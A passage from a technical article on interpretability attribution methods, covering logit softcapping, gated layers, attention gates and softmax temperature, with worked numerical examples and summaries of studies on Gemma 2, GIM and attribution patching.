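We find the removal effect of each contribution by taking it out, applying the cap again, and subtracting the result from the original capped logit of 22.85. Without A, the raw logit is −10 and the capped logit is −9.65, so the removal effect of A is 22.85 − (−9.65) = 32.5. Without B, the raw logit is 10 and the capped logit is 9.65, so the effect is 22.85 − 9.65 = 13.2. Without C, the raw logit doubles to 60, but the capped logit rises only to 28.92, so the effect is 22.85 − 28.92 ≈ −6.1.

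The first-order attribution multiplies each raw contribution by the slope at 30, which is 0.42. Proportional rescaling instead multiplies each one by the ratio of the capped logit to the raw logit, which is 22.85 / 30 = 0.76.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw contribution (DLA) | 40 | 20 | −30 | 30 |
| Removal effect | 32.5 | 13.2 | −6.1 | 39.6 |
| First-order attribution | 16.8 | 8.4 | −12.6 | 12.6 |
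| Proportional rescaling | 30.5 | 15.2 | −22.8 | 22.85 |

C's raw contribution is strongly suppressive and 1.5 times the size of B's, but removing C changes the capped logit less than half as much as removing B does. On this input, the frozen norm, the slope and the ratio each multiply every contribution by the same number, so none of these methods can show that B matters more than C.

The difference arises because each removal crosses a different part of the curve. A component's removal effect equals its raw contribution times the average slope between the raw logits with and without it. That average is 0.81 for A, whose removal moves the raw logit from 30 to −10, and 0.20 for C, whose removal moves it from 30 to 60. The first-order attribution uses the slope at 30 for both, so it gives A about half of its removal effect and C about twice its removal effect.

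This pattern holds in general for tokens with high logits. First-order attributions overstate the effect of components that lower the logit, because removing them pushes it further into the flat region. They understate the effect of components that raise it, unless removing one would push the raw logit far below zero.

C's small effect also depends on A. If A were already gone, removing C would raise the capped logit from −9.65 to 17.48, a change of 27.1, which is nearly the full 30. With A present, the change is only 6.1 points, but that still multiplies the odds against a token whose logit stays the same by about 430. A change of 30 points would multiply them by about ten trillion, so the raw contribution greatly overstates C's effect on the model's log-odds when A is present.

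### A shared offset starts to matter

Adding the same number to every logit no longer leaves the probabilities unchanged if the addition comes before a cap.

Take two tokens with raw logits of 45 and 40. With k = 30, the capped logits are 27.15 and 26.10, so the log-odds are 1.05 and the first token is about three times as probable as the second. If we subtract 40 from both raw logits, they become 5 and 0, and the log-odds are 4.95. The first token is now about 140 times as probable, although the raw difference is still 5.

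An identity for tanh separates the two influences. For raw logits x and y,

g(x) − g(y) = g(x − y) · (1 − g(x) · g(y) / k²)

The first factor depends only on the difference between the raw logits and is 4.95 in both cases. The second depends on how large the two raw logits are relative to the cap. It is 0.21 for the pair with larger logits and 1 for the other.

Suppose that component D adds 40 to both logits and component E adds 5 to the first. In raw log-odds, D contributes 0 and E contributes 5. Removing D raises the model's log-odds from 1.05 to 4.95, a removal effect of −3.9, while removing E lowers them to 0. D therefore has a much larger effect than E, despite its zero contribution. D is like the component that only lengthens the residual stream before a norm, to which DLA also assigns zero even though it makes the model less confident.

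Analysts usually remove shared offsets deliberately. Chen and colleagues explain why with GPT-2, whose raw logit for the target token is around −100. That level is arbitrary because training never determines it, so a method that distributes the whole logit among the components would mostly explain the offset. In a capped model, the level is not arbitrary. With a cap of 30, raw logits of −95 and −100 would differ by only 0.03 after the cap, so there is training pressure to keep the logits of competing tokens where the curve is steeper.

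The usual remedy is to centre the unembedding by subtracting the average unembedding vector. In a capped model this changes the probabilities, because it shifts all the raw logits before they reach the cap. Subtracting the average capped logit after the cap would leave the probabilities unchanged, but that average isn't a linear function of the stream, so the analyst can't build it into the weights. Centring doesn't affect a raw log-odds attribution, since the average vector cancels between the two tokens. But an analyst who runs the centred model, or works out how far into the cap its logits lie, will get wrong numbers.

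TransformerLens (2025), a widely used library for inspecting language models, centres the unembedding by default. In its January 2025 code, the standard loading function turns centring off if the model caps its final logits, and prints a warning that softcapping is not invariant to an added constant. The lower-level function that processes a set of weights also centres by default but doesn't check for a cap, so a researcher who calls it directly on a capped model has to turn centring off by hand.

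The same code caps the logits before returning them, but its function for looking up a token's readout direction returns the plain unembedding vector. Contributions computed with that vector add up to the raw logit. In the example with A, B and C, the contributions would sum to 30, while the model would output 22.85. The analyst could easily mistake the gap for a missing component.

### Gemma 2 with and without its cap

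The examples above use invented numbers, so they don't show how far real logits extend into the range where the cap compresses them. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in Gemma 2 as part of a larger study of activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal state from one run of the model into another.

Each of their tests uses two prompts that call for different next tokens, and the score is the log-odds between those tokens. They copy the final stream, or one direction of it, from the second prompt's run into the first. Copying the whole final stream at the last position changes the score by exactly as much as replacing the whole prompt. They compare the exact effects of copying with first-order estimates, which multiply the change in the state by the gradient at the midpoint between the two states.

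At that midpoint, the raw logits of the two tokens had a median size of 1.4 times the cap, or about 42. The slope there is 0.22, so raising a raw logit by one point raises the capped logit by less than a quarter of a point. Gemma 2 therefore normally operates on the flat part of the curve on these tasks, at least for the tokens that researchers want to explain.

Tanyel and Ayvaz then removed the cap and repeated the measurements with the same weights, prompts and internal states. The table shows five measures of how well the first-order approximation describes the model, alongside the range for the study's three other families of large models.

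| Measure (median over tasks, except the second row) | With cap | Without cap | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the first-order estimate from the total effect | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.025–0.039 |
| Share of tasks where a trained direction beats the predicted maximum | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Error in predicting that maximum from an angle | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.046–0.050 |
| Agreement of gradients between prompts (1 = identical direction) | 0.98049 | 0.99988 | 0.99995–0.99996 |
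| Excess of the exact effect over the first-order effect, along the shared readout direction | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.027–0.038 |

Removing the cap brings three of Gemma 2's measures within the range of the other model families, and closes 74.5% and 99.6% of the gap on the other two. The cap therefore explains most, but not all, of the difference between Gemma 2 and the other families on these measures.

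The second row concerns the upper limit that the first-order approximation predicts for the effect of copying any single direction. In 40 of 190 tasks, at least one direction that the researchers had trained to produce a large effect significantly exceeded this limit. In the main set of 71 tasks, the median ratio of the true maximum to the predicted maximum was 1.26. Without the cap, no trained direction exceeded the limit.

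The fourth row follows from the form of the gradient. Without a cap, the gradient of the log-odds between tokens y and y′ with respect to the normalized stream is u_y − u_y′, the same vector for every prompt. With a cap, it is

g′(z_y) · u_y − g′(z_y′) · u_y′

The cap gives the two unembedding vectors different weights, which change with the prompt. A linear attribution needs one fixed readout vector w, and with the cap there isn't one, even when the norm is frozen. But an agreement of 0.98 is still high, so the direction changes only a little on a task that always compares the same two tokens.

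### Why the norm and the cap do more damage together

The cap's curvature alone accounts for little of the error. Tanyel and Ayvaz consider a token at the median depth whose raw logit moves by the median amount, about 10 points or a third of the cap. Multiplying that move by the cap's slope at the move's midpoint gives the change in the capped logit to within 1.2%.

But the raw logit doesn't change linearly between the two final states. If the states have equal length but different directions, their average is shorter than either, so the final norm divides it by a smaller number, which pushes the raw logits at the midpoint away from zero. In Gemma 2, these midpoint logits are further from zero than the average of their two end values by a median of about 1.3 points, or 0.042 times the cap. For a raw logit 42 points from zero, a shift of this size lowers the slope of the cap from about 0.233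 to 0.216. The first-order estimate uses this lower slope for the whole change, so it is too small.

Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated from the model's recorded raw logits that, with the real, bent path, the cap makes the exact effect about 15% larger relative to the first-order estimate. With a straight path, the cap would make it only about 3% larger. A measurement with the model's actual gradients gives 14%. They call this explanation exploratory, but they prove the direction of the error when the logits stay deep in the cap, the norm bends them outward, and the copied state raises one token while lowering the other. The first two conditions hold in a median of 96% of cases per task.

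An analyst who checks the norm and the cap separately could therefore conclude that both errors are small and still miss most of their joint effect. The depth of the logits is a useful warning sign. Over 57 tasks, it had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how far the cap pushed the true maximum above the predicted one, although this too was exploratory. The measure used to rank the tasks before training, the distance that the raw logits move, had a correlation of 0.57.

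All of these results come from one capped model, and they test gradient estimates at the final stream rather than DLA. They don't show how often the cap would reverse the ranking of two attention heads. To measure this, someone would have to compare raw contributions with removal effects head by head, as Baroni and colleagues did for the norm.

### Ways round the cap

An analyst can stop before the cap and explain the raw logit. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) cites similar advice from the developers of the attribution method DeepLIFT, who recommended explaining the scores before a final squashing function. DLA contributions then still sum exactly to the raw logit, and since the cap preserves order, the raw logits show which token wins, but not how confident the model is. For the pair with raw logits 45 and 40, attributing the raw difference would account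 for 5 nats when the model's log-odds are 1.05.

Multiplying by the local slope suits questions about small changes, such as a slight weakening of one head. The results add up to the product of the slope and the raw logit, which was 12.6 in the example with A, B and C. They shrink toward zero as the logit moves further into saturation. This problem predates language-model caps, and *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) notes that gradients are close to zero in networks whose tanh or sigmoid units are saturated. Small changes have little effect when the gradient is near zero, but removing a large component may still change the output a lot.

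Proportional rescaling makes the contributions sum to the capped logit. Scaling all the contributions up together from zero and averaging the slope along the way gives the same result, so the choice isn't arbitrary. The ratio of capped to raw logit always lies between 0 and 1, so it stays bounded even when the raw logit is near zero. For log-odds, each token needs its own ratio. In the example with D and E, the ratios are 0.603 for the first token and 0.653 for the second, so D gets 40 × 0.603 − 40 × 0.653 = −1.97 and E gets 5 × 0.603 = 3.02, which add up to 1.05. D's contribution is now negative, although its removal effect of −3.9 is about twice as large in magnitude.

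If the norm is frozen, switching off the cap makes the readout linear again. Tanyel and Ayvaz do this only as a diagnostic, and use the released model for all their other results. The uncapped model has the same internal states and ranks the tokens in the same order, but its probabilities are much more extreme. For the pair of tokens with logits of 45 and 40, the odds would rise from about 3:1 to about 150:1, so probabilities from the altered model don't describe the released one.

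Direct effects don't require any of these approximations. The exact calculation for the final norm takes little compute, and because the cap acts on one number per token, the only extra step is to apply the cap to the recomputed logits. This also captures the interaction between the norm and the cap. The only drawback is that the removal effects don't add up to the capped logit. In the example, they added up to 39.6, while the capped logit was 22.85.

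How automated tools handle the cap is less clear. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, a library that draws graphs of how features influence each other and the output. Both of their case studies use Gemma 2. The library freezes the attention patterns and the norms' scaling factors, and lets users attribute from single logits or from differences between logits. The paper's description of the method doesn't specify whether "logit" means the raw or the capped value, or how the cap's slope is treated. The library's PyPI page adds that users can specify a direction as the target. If that is a direction in the final stream, such as u_y − u_y′, the target is a raw score, which the cap doesn't affect.

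By default, the library uses TransformerLens, whose forward pass includes the cap, and selects which logits to explain by their probabilities. A graph could therefore show probabilities computed after the cap next to contributions computed before it. To check, a user can add up all the direct contributions to one logit, including the error and bias terms, and compare the total with the logit's raw and capped values.

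### A tanh in place of the norm

Dynamic Tanh, which researchers proposed in 2025 as a replacement for normalization layers, puts a saturating function at the point where the norm used to be. It computes

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number and γ and β are the same kind of learned weights and offsets as in LayerNorm. The function acts on each coordinate of the stream separately and doesn't measure the length of the vector.

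This removes one kind of interaction. In the earlier example with the stream (6, 8), component B lowered the logit only by lengthening the stream. With Dynamic Tanh, removing B would not change that logit.

The cap makes components that write to the same coordinate interact through saturation. Suppose α = 1 and two components each add 3 to one coordinate. The output there is tanh(6), almost exactly 1. Removing either component leaves tanh(3) ≈ 0.995, so each has a removal effect of about 0.005, while removing both lowers the output to 0. First-order attribution assigns each component less than 0.0001, and proportional rescaling assigns each half of the output.

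The analyst can still split the output exactly by freezing the ratio tanh(αxᵢ) / xᵢ for each coordinate i and multiplying every component's value in that coordinate by it. But Dynamic Tanh has a different ratio for every coordinate, whereas a norm divides the whole vector by one number. A component that writes mainly to saturated coordinates therefore loses more of its contribution than one that writes to coordinates near zero, and the ranking of the components can change when the ratios change.

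Scaling up the whole stream also changes the output of Dynamic Tanh, so the first-order attributions need not cancel as they do after a norm. Because tanh is bounded, the logits are bounded too, however large the stream becomes. The constant divisors that Baroni and colleagues put into GPT-2 do not bound them.

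## How is credit divided when one signal multiplies another?

The final norm and the softcap act after the components' contributions are summed. Inside the layers, the model also multiplies signals together, and both factors usually depend on the same input. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither factor produces any part of it alone. Dividing credit for the product between them therefore requires a rule, and the choice of rule depends on the question being asked.

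### Where a transformer multiplies

The gated MLPs in most current models are variants of the gated linear unit (GLU). If x is the layer's input and W, V and W₂ are learned matrices, two common forms are:

GLU: (σ(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂

SwiGLU: (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂

The sigmoid σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and Swish(a) = a · σ(a). In both forms, each neuron multiplies a gate computed from xW by a value from xV. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared such layers in a model trained to fill in missing text, with parameter count and computation held equal. The average loss on held-out text was 1.636 with SwiGLU, 1.663 with GLU and 1.677 with an ungated layer. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become standard in open models such as Llama 3,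 DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

An attention head also computes products. Its output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ · (xⱼ W_V W_O)

where sᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, xⱼW_V is the value vector at j, and W_O maps the result back to the residual stream. The weights come from another product, the query at i times the key at j.

Some newer models then multiply the head's result by a gate. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 designs and got the best results by multiplying the weighted sum of values by σ(xᵢW_g) just before W_O, where W_g is another learned matrix. *Gated attention* (Raschka) lists several models with this gate. Qwen3-Next has it in 12 of its 48 layers and Trinity Large in all 60. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar gate.

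In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The router computes weights p = softmax(xW_r), and the layer usually outputs the sum of p_e(x) · E_e(x) over the chosen experts, where E_e(x) is the output of expert e. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chooses 10 of 512 experts for each token, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

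That model also gates its residual stream. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a stream with four parallel branches, which each layer reads through a gate with a separate value for every coordinate. LMSYS adds that the model computes how much of a layer's output to write to each branch. Tracing a component's output into a later layer therefore involves multiplications that an ordinary transformer does not have.

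### Dividing a product of 2 and 3

Suppose a gate of 2 multiplies a value of 3, giving 6, and the baseline is zero for both.

| Method | Gate | Value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the gate | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Removal | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Freezing the gate at 2 makes the output a linear function of the value, so the value receives all the credit. This shows what passed through the gate, given how far the gate was open. An analyst could just as well freeze the value and give the gate the full credit of 6.

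Removal measures how much the output falls without one factor. Setting either factor to zero eliminates the whole product, so each factor is credited with 6.

Gradient times input measures the output's sensitivity to small proportional changes. Raising either factor by 1% raises the output by 1%, or 0.06. Raising both raises it by about 0.12, which is why the attributions sum to 12. Each attribution matches the effect of removing that factor because the output is linear in each factor when the other stays fixed.

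The half rule splits the total equally between the two factors. It gives the same answer as switching the factors on one at a time, in both orders, and averaging what each one adds. The first factor switched on adds nothing and the second adds 6, so each averages 3. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint payoff in game theory.

In a SwiGLU layer, the gate is a nonlinear function of the stream, so gradient times input may no longer match the effect of removal. If xW is 2 and xV is 3, the neuron's output is 2 × 0.881 × 3 = 5.28. The first-order attribution is also 5.28 for xV, but it is 6.54 for xW. If xW is −2 instead, the output is −0.72 and the attribution of xW is +0.54, which has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of removal. This happens because Swish dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, then returns toward zero as they become more negative.

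The examples so far explain the gate and the value separately, but we usually want to explain the effect of a residual stream component, which may feed both. If a single component supplies the whole gate and the whole value, removing it lowers the output by 6, but its first-order attribution is 6 + 6 = 12. The half rule correctly gives 6. If one component supplies the gate and another the value, removing either lowers the output by 6, but the half rule gives each only 3.

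### What frozen gates and attention patterns hide

Suppose component A affects only the gate and component B affects only the value. If the gate is frozen, B gets all 6 points, even though the output would be zero without A. For example, A might detect that a text is in French and open the gate of a neuron that promotes the word "le". An attribution with frozen gates would credit whatever feeds that neuron's value and omit the detection of French.

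The same happens with a frozen router. The experts' inputs get credit for what the experts computed, but nothing gets credit for the choice of experts. Gradients only partly solve this, because they capture how a small change would affect the chosen experts' weights, but not that it might make the router choose another expert. If two experts have router weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and the layer uses only the higher one, lowering the first weight and raising the second by just over 0.01 each would switch the layer to the other expert.

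Freezing an attention pattern removes the credit that would otherwise go to the queries and keys. The head's output then divides exactly among the positions it attends to, but the attribution doesn't show why the head attends to them.

A well-studied example is the prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Alice". In GPT-2 small, certain late heads copy a name to the output. Earlier heads respond to the repeated "Bob" and change the late heads' queries so that the late heads attend less to that name. Chen and colleagues split the late heads' attention scores among the components that had written to the stream. Among earlier heads, those that suppress the repeated name had a median rank of 1 when the query side was split and 10 when the key side was split. An attribution that freezes attention omits this influence on the queries.

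Chen and colleagues also compared two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass credit backward by fixed rules. One version passes credit through the attention weights and the other freezes them. For the prediction of "Bob" over "Alice", the second "Bob" in the prompt received 2.1% of the positive credit in the first version and 26.2% in the frozen one. The frozen version captures the copying of the name but misses much of the suppression. These percentages have no ground truth, but the difference is what we would expect from the known mechanism. On 300 ordinary sentences, the frozen version was also worse at identifying which input tokens affect the prediction, scoring 0.049 against 0.066 on a test in which random rankings score about zero.

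Attributions that freeze attention can still rank heads usefully. Gema and colleagues score heads by multiplying each frozen attention weight by how far the corresponding value pushes toward the answer. Except in Gemma-3-27B, ranking heads by the weights alone worked about as well or worse. After the top 50 heads in Qwen3-32B were disabled, answer quality was 0.077 when the full product chose the heads and 0.346 when the weights alone did, where a lower score means the ranking found heads that mattered more.

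To disable a head, Gema and colleagues replaced its query with an average one, so their test changed the factor that their scores hold fixed. When they ranked heads by patching each one, only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten. They therefore interpret their top heads as important collectively, and the high scores do not establish that each head matters individually.

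### Gates on attention outputs

In a model with gated attention, the attention weights no longer show how much of each value reaches the stream. *TSGate* (2026), which studies image-generating transformers, shows algebraically that the gate multiplies the contributions from all positions in a channel by the same number, so the effective weights add up to the gate's value instead of 1. The gate therefore changes how much the head writes in that channel but not the relative weights of the positions.

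Gates are often nearly closed. In the best design Qiu and colleagues tested, the average gate value was 0.116. Two heads with identical attention patterns can therefore have very different effects, and ranking heads by attention alone would miss the difference.

The gates also changed where heads attend. The model directed an average of 46.7% of its attention to the first token without them and 4.8% with them. Because attention weights must add up to 1, an ungated head with nothing useful to add has to put its weight on a token that contributes little to its output. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), an output gate lets a head suppress its output without attending to such a token.

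In either arrangement, a frozen attribution gives almost no credit to a head that writes almost nothing, whether the head found nothing relevant or another component switched it off. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to examine the queries and keys, and also the output gates if the model has them.

### When the attention softmax hides important positions

Unfreezing the attention weights so that the gradient passes through the softmax may not fix the attribution, because the gradient can be close to zero for a position that matters a great deal.

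Let aⱼ be the attention score of position j and sⱼ its weight after the softmax. If gⱼ is the rate at which the model's output changes with sⱼ, then the gradient with respect to the score is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where z is the output and the sum runs over all positions. Raising one score takes weight away from the other positions, so only the differences between positions count. The gradient is small if position j has almost all the weight, or if the positions that share the weight have similar effects.

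An attention head is saturated when one position dominates its attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and the first has a score 6 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.9975. If we replace the first position's key and its score falls by 12 points, its weight drops to 0.0025. The gradient at the starting point gives a predicted drop of only 0.03, because the softmax is almost flat there.

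Redundancy can have the same effect without any saturation. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with three positions whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If we remove either of the first two scores, the softmax shifts all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. If we remove both, all the weight goes to the third position and the output falls to 0. The first two scores each have zero gradient and no effect when removed individually, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

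Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They looked for it among the attention weights with the most influence on the output, counting a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects. They found cases in every input, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Because they selected for nearly equal effects, the small gradients in these cases follow partly from the definition. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate removals, and this evidence doesn't depend on the definition.

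### Two corrections

*AtP*, a 2024 paper on attribution patching by Kramár and colleagues, proposes handling saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly after replacing a query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the two-position example, this gives the true drop of 0.995 in the weight instead of the predicted 0.03. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

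The method was tested on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country a city is in, ordinary attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and recomputing the softmax corrected most of these errors. The evaluation measured how well the method finds important components, not how accurately it estimates the sizes of their effects.

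Kramár and colleagues also address cases where a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating one can hide the component. They block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Two of the neurons this method recovered had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The method needs an extra backward pass for each layer, and it helped less when they averaged results over many prompts.

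Recomputing the softmax does not solve the redundancy problem. If two positions carry the same information, the exact effect of changing one of them is still zero. Edin and colleagues instead try to estimate the effect of changing several positions together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), runs the model normally but makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2, which makes them more even.
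- It freezes the divisors of the norms.
- It halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply, namely at queries times keys, attention weights times values, and MLP gates times values.

Suppose the third position in the redundancy example has a score 6 points below the other two. At a temperature of 1, its weight is 0.0012 and the gradient for the first score is 0.0006. At a temperature of 2, the third position's weight rises to 0.024 and the same formula gives 0.012, about twenty times as much. The contrast with the third position, which matters if both redundant positions disappear, now counts for more.

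Edin and colleagues explain the halving with the product of a query and a key computed from the same input. If the input is 3 and its weights are 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Gradient times input gives 360, which halving corrects to 180. But the correction is exact only when the baseline is zero. If we replace the input of 3 with 2, the product falls by 100, whereas the gradient gives an estimate of 120 and half the gradient gives 60. For small changes, the ordinary gradient is nearly exact and halving makes it wrong by a factor of two. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is also limited because a component may contribute much more to one factor than to the other.

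The GIM paper reports results on a benchmark for finding circuits, the sets of connections in a model responsible for a behaviour. The test keeps a fraction of the connections, replaces the signals on the rest with those from a contrasting prompt, and compares the resulting log-odds of the correct answer with the full model's. A score of 1 means the circuits match the full model on average across circuit sizes. GIM scored 2.13 on average, against 1.56 for the next best method with results on every task and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching.

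Scores above 1 mean that the circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out connections that work against that answer. GIM is therefore good at distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones. GIM did about as well as the established methods on a second measure, which penalizes any departure from the full model and ignores the signs of the attributions.

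The benchmark also supports the argument that removing one connection at a time can be misleading. Exact patching of individual connections scored 2.30 on the name-completion task in GPT-2, slightly above GIM's 2.24. But in Qwen2.5-0.5B it scored 1.21 on that task, against GIM's 2.02, and 0.85 on multiple-choice questions, against GIM's 2.47.

To find out which change matters most, Edin and colleagues left out each change in turn. They tested this on token attribution, which takes less computation, by removing the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens from the input. Removing high-ranked tokens should lower the model's output a lot, and removing low-ranked ones should lower it very little. The table averages their results over five models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

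| Method | Fall after removing high-ranked tokens (higher is better) | Fall after removing low-ranked tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Without the temperature change | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Without freezing the norms | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Without halving | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Halving the credit and freezing the norms account for most of GIM's advantage here, and the temperature change accounts for little. The temperature change may matter more for finding circuits, where Edin and colleagues did not run this comparison. It also estimates the effect of removing several positions together, and GIM applies it everywhere, as if redundant positions were always removed together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, since an intervention may affect only one of them.

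### Keeping the product in pairs

The need for a rule disappears if credit goes to pairs of components instead of single ones. Suppose component A supplies 1.5 of a gate of 2 and 1 of a value of 3, and component B supplies the rest. Multiplying out gives four terms:

| | Value from A (1) | Value from B (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate from A (1.5) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Gate from B (0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

The terms add up to 6, and they also give the exact removal effects. Removing A eliminates every term that involves it and leaves 1, so its effect is 5. Removing B leaves 1.5, so its effect is 4.5. The two effects add up to 9.5 rather than 6 because both include the mixed terms, which total 3.5.

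Credit can be assigned exactly to pairs of input directions in a bilinear MLP, which omits the Swish function and computes (xW ⊙ xV)W₂. Each pair has a fixed effect on the output, which researchers can read from the weights without running the model. In Shazeer's experiment, the bilinear layer reached a loss of 1.648, only slightly above SwiGLU's 1.636 and below the ungated layer's 1.677.

*Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) cites work by Pearce and colleagues suggesting that structure in such layers is easier to find by decomposing the weights than by examining single neurons. The paper's own experiments, on one-layer transformers trained on small arithmetic tasks, give similar evidence for ordinary GLUs. On addition modulo 113, models with GLUs still learned the periodic patterns that solve the task, but spread them over many neurons instead of concentrating them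 in individual ones. Credit assigned to single neurons may therefore reveal less about a gated layer than about an ungated one.

Most released models use SwiGLU, where splitting a neuron's output into pairs requires freezing part of the activation. Since Swish(a) = a · σ(a), an analyst can freeze σ(a) and split the remaining product a · v, where v is the value. The terms add up to the neuron's output on that input, but they no longer give the exact effect of removing a component, because removing it would also change σ(a). The number of terms also grows quickly. A hundred components form 10,000 ordered pairs in one layer, and a second bilinear layer produces products of four components.

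He and colleagues split the attention scores of their Othello model into contributions from pairs of features in the same way, with the norms frozen. Chen and colleagues use less computation by splitting only one side at a time. They keep the full query and divide the key among the components that produced it, or the reverse, which gives one term per component instead of one per pair.

A component can contribute to the scores without affecting attention, because only differences between positions change the weights. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much a component's contribution varies from position to position. They tested this measure on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters by removing a component from the input of all later attention layers and recording how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the measure and the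 drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the model. For a similar measure of influence on later MLPs, it was 0.86 to 0.96.

These correlations show that the scores help find influential components, but passing credit from the logits back through a head still requires a convention for dividing it. Chen and colleagues give a third each to the query, the key and the value. GIM halves the gradient at each product, so the path through the values, which crosses one product, gets a factor of a half, and the paths through the queries and keys, which cross two, get a quarter. Neither convention follows from the model's arithmetic, so two methods can give a component different amounts of credit even if they use the same attention weights and values.

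## How do softmax and temperature change what is being explained?

Gates and attention weights act inside the layers. At the very end, the model divides every logit by the temperature and applies softmax, so the probability of token y is

p_y = exp(z_y / T) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An analyst can explain a score from before this step or from after it. The choice matters because the same component can raise one score for a token and lower another.

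### Four scores for the same token

Researchers explain at least four scores for a token y: the logit z_y, the log-probability ln p_y, the probability p_y, and the log-odds against one rival token y′. At temperature T, the log-odds are (z_y − z_y′) / T.

In an example vocabulary of three tokens, the target has a logit of 2, a rival has 0 and a third token has 2. The table shows the target's scores at temperature 1, before and after we add 10 to all three logits.

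| Score of the target | Original | After adding 10 to every logit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 12 |
| Log-odds against the rival | 2 | 2 |
| Log-probability | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Probability | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Adding the same constant to every logit changes the logits but not the probability p_y. In the formula for p_y, the addition multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

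Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged even if that amount depends on the input. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities on every input while their logits respond to different parts of it.

Lerma and Lucas demonstrated this with an image classifier in a companion paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They altered the network so that all its logits shifted together by an amount that depended on the image, which left the probabilities unchanged. Heatmaps of the image regions that most affect a logit then highlighted an irrelevant region, while heatmaps for a probability did not change. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the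 probabilities. They add that ordinary training might produce such a difference between the two kinds of heatmap by accident, but they show only a few examples and do not measure how often it happens.

The argument also applies to language models. Such an alteration would change a direct logit attribution (DLA) of a single logit but not a DLA of log-odds.

Log-odds require the analyst to pick a rival token to compare with the target, and often there is no obvious one. Chen and colleagues avoid the choice by centring the logits over the vocabulary, which in effect compares the target's logit with the average of all logits. A component's centred contribution is only a rough measure of how much it raises the target's probability, which is what they say it measures. The average gives every token the same weight, but most tokens have almost no probability, and raising their logits barely lowers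 the target's probability.

### How a component changes a log-probability

To find the correct weights, take the logarithm of the softmax formula:

ln p_y = z_y / T − ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T)

Suppose a component changes each logit zᵢ by a small amount Δzᵢ. The first term changes by Δz_y / T. The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ / T) divided by T times the sum, which is pᵢ / T. Therefore

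Δ ln p_y ≈ (Δz_y − Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ) / T

The component helps the target if it raises the target's logit by more than the probability-weighted average change in all tokens' logits. Lerma and Lucas derive the same expression at temperature 1 for the training loss, −ln p of the correct answer. They conclude that the gradient of the correct answer's logit does not capture the full effect on the loss, because the other logits change too.

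Dividing by the temperature T shrinks all effects equally, but T also changes the probabilities that serve as weights, which can reverse a component's effect.

Suppose one component adds 1 to the target token's logit, 3 to a rival's and nothing to a third token's. With these contributions included, the three logits are 2, 0 and 2. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.468, 0.063 and 0.468. The component's average contribution, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.468 × 1 + 0.063 × 3 = 0.66, so its effect on the target's log-probability is 1 − 0.66 = +0.34. At temperature 5, the probabilities are 0.374, 0.251 and 0.374. The weighted average rises to 1.13, and the effect becomes (1 − 1.13) / 5 = −0.03.

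| Effect of the component on the target | T = 1 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds against the rival | −2 | −0.4 |
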